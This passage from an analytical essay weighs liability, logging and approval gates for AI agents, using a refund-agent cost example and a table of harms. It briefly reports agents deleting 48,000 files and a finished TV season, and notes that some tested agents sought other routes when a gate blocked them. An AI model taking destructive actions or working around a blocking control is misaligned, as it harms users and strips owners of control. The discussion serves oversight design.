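*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that combining liability with rules may be best when money can only partly make up for a harm, as after a death or serious injury. Many harms from agents are less serious but still hard to reverse.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. It must have been saved in full, whoever restores it must need no one else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. They point out that a log may meet only the first. If the refund agent pays a thief, the log shows how much left the account, but the shop needs a bank's help to get the money back, and the thief may have spent it.

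By contrast, if the gate wrongly blocks a refund, the shop can usually fix the mistake by issuing the refund later. The best argument for strict limits on actions that are hard to undo is that wrongly blocking one is often much easier to correct than wrongly allowing it. This argument does not hold if the delay itself does harm or the customer gives up.

Sorting actions by reversibility takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi gave 536 tools draft labels in five classes, with 62% in the safest class, which covers tools that only read information, and 21% in the least reversible. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools with an AI's help, 75 ratings matched the labels and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. Using the labels would not have reduced the number of approval prompts. On 1,209 recorded harmless runs, a gate based on them would have triggered 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 for a simple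 rule based on whether a tool reads or changes data.

Undoing an action can also cause new harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring an old copy of a file erased legitimate changes made since. The size of the harm also matters, because a $2 overpayment may be impossible to recover but still too small to justify an approval prompt. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by both reversibility and impact. It warns that overly coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are a burden to maintain.

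The speed of the harm determines whether anyone can step in. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Someone who responded to an alert after two minutes would have been too late. Speed matters most when there is no backup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and months of work.

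Liability and complaints also depend on somebody noticing the harm. Shavell (2008) explains that liability makes use of what victims know, which helps when they see the harm before the authorities do. But complaints and lawsuits give the shop little reason to prevent harm that customers never notice, such as a leak of their addresses.

These three properties suggest which mechanism should carry most of the weight for different harms:

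| Harm | Can somebody undo it? | How fast is it? | Who notices? | What should carry most weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop refuses a refund it owes | Usually, by paying | Slow | The customer | An owner who reads complaints and can overrule the gate |
| Fraudsters collect many small refunds | Rarely | Weeks | Perhaps nobody | Records, with alerts on totals |
| An agent deletes a live database | Only with a good backup | Seconds | Users, quickly | Constraint, including a delay before deletion |
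| An agent leaks customers' addresses | No | Seconds | Perhaps nobody | Constraint on what it can read and send |
| A recruitment agent rejects qualified people | Partly | Months | No single candidate sees the pattern | Records of all decisions, and an owner who can change the criteria |
| An agent breaks into another company | Partly | Hours or days | The victim, who may not know whose agent it was | Constraint, with attribution so that the victim can claim |

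### When rules and liability work better together

In Shavell's model, it is often best to combine a rule with liability. The rule sets a minimum for companies that have little fear of lawsuits, while liability gives more dangerous companies a reason to exceed it. Because liability also deters harm, the rule can be less strict than it would need to be alone. Liability adds nothing to the rule if companies rarely face lawsuits or have few assets, and the rule is unnecessary if victims always sue and companies can always pay.

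Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a different reason for combining regulation and liability. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have, and it learns what the court thinks only after the accident. Kolstad and colleagues' 1987 working paper shows that this uncertainty can lead companies to take too little care or too much.

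Suppose the shop has to decide how many refunds to review. If it is fairly sure that a court would expect 5%, reviewing 6% avoids almost all liability at little extra cost, so it may review more than is worthwhile. If the court might expect anything from 1% to 30%, reviewing one more percentage point barely changes the shop's chance of losing, so it may review too few and hope for a lenient court. A minimum standard helps when the shop is this unsure, but makes things worse when the shop is fairly sure and already reviews too many.

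The same paper shows that the minimum should generally be lower than the ideal level of care, because fear of liability makes companies do more than the minimum. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), commenting on the paper, found that the argument needs one mild extra assumption. The argument also depends on courts being able to find a company negligent even if it met the minimum. If compliance were a complete defence, a company would have little legal reason to do more.

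Courts have had little chance to decide what counts as reasonable supervision of an AI agent, so many companies are probably uncertain enough about their legal duties to take too little care. This supports modest minimum duties now, such as narrow credentials and basic logs. It is a weaker argument for detailed rules, and it wouldn't apply to a company that already checks too much because it fears lawsuits.

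The same approach can work inside the shop. The chief operating officer could set a few limits for every agent and make the head of customer service answer for whatever else the agents do. If she has real authority and faces real consequences, those limits can be fairly loose. Otherwise, they have to be strict enough to work without her.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the refund agent takes 10,000 actions a month. Fifty of them are wrong, and each mistake costs the shop $80, for a total of $4,000 a month. The shop can add a gate, a monthly log review, or both.

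The gate stops 80% of the wrong actions, which saves $3,200. It also stops 3% of the 9,950 correct ones, and each of those stops costs the shop $5 in staff time, or about $1,492 in total. The review costs $800, finds 70% of the errors and recovers 90% of the money lost on those.

| Choice | Loss prevented or recovered | Cost | Net gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate only | $3,200 | $1,492 | $1,708 |
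| Review only | $2,520 | $800 | $1,720 |
| Gate and review | $3,704 | $2,292 | $1,412 |

The gate and the review are almost equally good, so small changes in the figures could change which is better. If a wrong stop cost $10 instead of $5, the gate would gain only $215. Using both is worse than using either alone, because the gate leaves only $800 of losses and the review recovers $504 of that, which is less than the review costs.

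These figures hold only if the shop acts on everything the review finds. If it acts on only 40% of the findings, the review's net gain falls from $1,720 to $208. If an owner raises that share to 90%, the net gain rises to $1,468. Her work is therefore worth $1,260 a month before the cost of her time, enough to pay for 21 hours at $60 an hour.

If, instead of the 50 small errors, one action a month causes $50,000 of damage and the shop can recover only 10% of it, the gate gains about $38,500 and the review $2,700. Nearly all of this gap comes from the shop's inability to undo the damage, since the review would gain $34,200 if the shop could recover all the money. The rest comes from the size of the harm, which makes the cost of wrong stops almost irrelevant.

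A disaster every month is unrealistic, but with wrong stops costing about $1,500 a month, the gate would break even if the disaster would otherwise happen about once every 27 months. The shop could also gate only the dangerous tool. If 100 actions a month use that tool, wrong stops would cost about $15 a month, and the gate would pay for itself even if the disaster would otherwise happen only once in 200 years. Strict limits therefore make most sense on the few tools that can do severe damage.

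### What the example leaves out

The example treats each month separately, so it leaves out learning. Suppose the shop learns from the review how to rewrite its rules so that the gate wrongly stops 2% of correct actions instead of 3%. Using both the gate and the review would then gain $1,909 a month, more than either alone did before. Once the shop had fixed the rules, it could review less often and gain even more.

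It also leaves out deterrence. If fraudsters hear that the shop checks its records and pursues false claims, some may stop trying. A fall from 50 wrong actions to 40 would raise the value of the review from $1,720 to $2,016. A gate might deter fraud too, or fraudsters might learn to keep each claim just under the cap.

The calculation's more serious omission is fairness to victims. The gate wrongly stops about 300 correct actions to prevent 40 wrong ones, and the $5 includes only the shop's costs. A customer who gives up on a $45 refund loses the whole amount, while the shop may record the unpaid money as a saving. A shop that chose its controls by this calculation alone could make money by refusing people what it owes them. Its duty to pay shouldn't depend on whether the gate is profitable.

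The combined figure is right only if the review is as likely to find an error the gate missed as any other error. But both may miss the same false kettle claims. If the review found only 30% of the errors that got past the gate, the net gain from using both would fall from $1,412 to about $1,124.

Finally, agents may change their behavior when a gate blocks them. In the airline tests, a blocked agent often corrected its mistake, which would make the gate more valuable than the example suggests. But the OpenAI agents looked for other routes. If an agent tried a $50,000 mistake three times, and the gate had an independent 80% chance of stopping each attempt, it would stop all three only 51% of the time. The gate's gain would fall from $38,500 to about $24,100, still roughly nine times the review's gain.
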